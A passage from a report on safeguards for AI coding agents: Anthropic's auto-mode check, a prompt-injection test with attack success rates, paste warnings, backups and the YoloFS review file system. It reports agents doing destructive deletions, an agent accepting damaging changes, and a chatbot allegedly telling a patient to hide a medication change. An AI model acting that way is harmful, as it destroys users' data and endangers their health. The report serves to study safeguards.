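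Less is known about false alarms. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work, but it doesn't say how many of the blocks were mistakes. If the false alarm rate were 0.4%, as in Anthropic's earlier test on employees' actions, false alarms alone would affect 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 actions.

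A false alarm usually causes little disruption, because Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

Automated checks can also reduce successful prompt injections. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 72 attacks ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's Codex, 19% of attempts succeeded with full access and 6% with Codex's automatic review. Against the Claude models, fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeeded without auto mode and none succeeded with it. Because the models resisted almost every attempt without auto mode, this part of the test provides very little evidence about how much auto mode helps.

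### Checks on packages

Checking that a package exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered the invented name. Download counts are also a poor guide, as Lanyado's popular but empty test package showed. A package's age is more useful, and it helped the engineer at Softjourn avoid a malicious package.

A company could apply this test automatically by refusing any package first published in the past few weeks. This would protect developers who never look at a package's history, but it would miss older malicious packages and block some legitimate new ones. A list of approved packages is safer, but someone has to review every addition, and developers have to wait for the review.

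### Warnings on pasted commands

Someone who pastes a chatbot's command into a terminal usually has no sandbox or second model to protect them. Apple added a warning for them in macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) reproduces the alert's text, which mentions chat agents as a common source of harmful instructions.

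Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes two kinds of alert:

- "Possible malware, Paste blocked" appears when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal pastes text from a source such as a website, chat agent or email app. The user can still choose "Paste Anyway".
- "Malware Detected, Paste Blocked" appears when the Mac recognises known malware in the command.

The first alert depends on who is pasting and where the text came from. According to acodega's *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, an unofficial analysis, even harmless text can trigger it. This design spares developers many false alarms but also leaves them without the warning, even though the criminals behind the fake Claude conversations were targeting developers.

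Microsoft's Windows Terminal warns people by default when they paste more than one line or more than 5 KiB of text (about 5,000 characters). According to Microsoft's *Interaction settings in Windows Terminal*, a line break can make a command run before the user has time to check it. Neither condition has much to do with whether the command is malicious. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's security software, points out in text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024) that the warning still relies on the user suspecting an attack. He also explains that Microsoft can't warn about every paste because, by his estimate, nothing bad is happening 99.99% of the time, so nearly all the warnings would be false alarms.

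Neither company appears to have published a test of how many people its warnings stop, but the criminals' behaviour is indirect evidence that the warnings work to some extent. By 8 April, about two weeks after Apple's release, some had switched to another app that comes with the Mac, according to Jamf's *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS*. They would have had little reason to switch if the warning had no effect, but their switch also limits how much the warning helps.

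Removing a feature can protect even people who completely believe a scam. Years ago, criminals were persuading people to paste code into the browser's address bar, so browsers began deleting the prefix that made the code run. Anyone who wanted to run it had to type the prefix themselves. Similarly, Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) advises organisations to disable the Run box for employees who don't need it. Those employees lose almost nothing, although Lawrence warns that people can run commands elsewhere in Windows.

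### Backups and version history

A backup helps even if every earlier safeguard has failed. If Maria's computer made a backup last night, she can restore her photographs and the project, and will lose only today's work. The backup has to be stored where the agent can't change it, or the command that deleted her files may delete it too.

Many programmers rely on Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. Git makes it easy to reverse a bad edit, but only in files the user has chosen to track, and people often exclude large files and files that contain passwords. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, normally inside the project, so Maria's command would delete the history along with everything else. Git would help her only if she had uploaded a copy to another computer.

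### How YoloFS holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues built an experimental system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It is a file system, the part of an operating system that stores and finds files, and it works on Linux. The name comes from "YOLO mode", slang for letting an agent run without asking permission. If Maria used it, her cleanup would go like this:

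1. The agent runs the command inside YoloFS, where it sees her files as usual.
2. When the command deletes a photograph, YoloFS records the deletion and hides the photograph from the agent. The real file stays where it is. If a command edits a file, YoloFS makes a copy and changes only the copy.
3. After the command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of everything that changed.
4. If the agent sees that it has deleted the home directory, it can return to the previous snapshot and try again. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version in case going back was the mistake.
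5. At the end, Maria sees the remaining changes. She can commit them, which applies them to her real files, or abort, which discards them. She can also leave the decision for later. The agent can't commit anything itself.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a cleanup script also deleted the project's documentation and backup files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the projects and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and undid the damage in eight, including the project with the cleanup script, without being told to look for anything unusual.

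In the other three projects, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. For example, a script copied a program to a new folder and deleted the original, and Claude assumed this was a normal part of the process. The real files were still intact because nobody had committed the changes.

Zhong and colleagues count these three as cases the user could correct, but no users took part. Someone who approves dangerous commands without reading them may commit dangerous changes just as carelessly. A list of deleted files is easier to understand than a command, but it can be very long. The researchers kept the projects small, with at most 41 lines of code, to make unexpected changes easier to detect. The eight self-corrections are more impressive because they didn't depend on a person.

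To see whether YoloFS gets in the way, the researchers also used 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file. A program answered the requests for permission:

| | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions without preventing it from finishing tasks. Codex, which used a sandbox, did equally well on this measure. Most of Gemini's failures came from a rule that blocked files outside the project, which shows how much a strict limit can interfere with an agent's work. But the tasks were very simple, and longer jobs may produce more conflicts.

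For Maria's command, the safeguards compare as follows:

| Safeguard | Photographs | Project | Cost in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that follows OpenAI's rules | Safe | Safe | Extra questions |
| Preview that she doesn't read | Lost | Lost | A short delay |
| Sandbox limited to the project | Safe | Lost | Some tests and builds fail |
| Automated check | Probably safe | Probably safe | Some false alarms |
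| YoloFS | Safe unless she commits | Safe unless she commits | A review at the end |
| Last night's backup | Recoverable | Recoverable, except today's work | Storage and setting it up |

A sensible combination is a sandbox to protect everything outside the project and a backup of everything inside it. Both are available now, and both work even if Maria misses the error.

### What undo can't repair

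Restoring a file doesn't help if the agent has already sent the passwords in it to a stranger. Undoing changes on Maria's own computer also can't recall an email or a bank transfer.

A safeguard for secrets has to act before anyone reads them. When a program tries to open a sensitive file, such as a key for logging in to other computers, YoloFS can stop the program and ask the user for permission. If the user doesn't answer in time, the program doesn't get the file. This protects a user who isn't paying attention, unless they click "allow" out of habit. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

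Taking a drug also can't be undone, although prompt treatment may limit the harm. In medicine, the closest equivalent to a preview is a review by a pharmacist or doctor before the patient makes a change. That check works only if the patient tells them about the change, which the chatbot allegedly advised Wan not to do. The man who bought sodium bromide online had no prescription for a pharmacist to question. So for health advice, much more depends on the model's answer, and OpenAI's published compliance scores don't show how often models get urgent cases right.

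### Do safeguards make people careless?

People may take more risks if they think a safeguard will protect them. Someone with automatic backups might stop reading commands, or give an agent access to more important files. Nobody appears to have tested this directly for sandboxes, backups or YoloFS.

Yan's experiment with an imaginary assistant comes closest to testing the objection. As the objection predicts, people accepted slightly more unrequested actions when a model had already approved some of the required ones, but the difference may be due to chance.

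Carelessness with permission prompts can also do only limited damage, because Anthropic's testers caught very few dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed. Even if auto mode had made every tester stop reading the prompts, the automated check would have prevented far more harm than their carelessness caused.

Heavier use is a more serious concern. According to Anthropic, people at companies that adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If auto mode caused that increase, harm per change would have to fall by at least a fifth to keep total harm from rising. The check probably reduces harm that much for the kinds of commands it catches, but Anthropic hasn't published figures for total harm before and after adoption.

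There is better evidence that strictness leads people to remove safeguards. For instance, Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off deletion protection before losing most of a project. A safeguard that held deletions for review could have stayed on during the cleanup.
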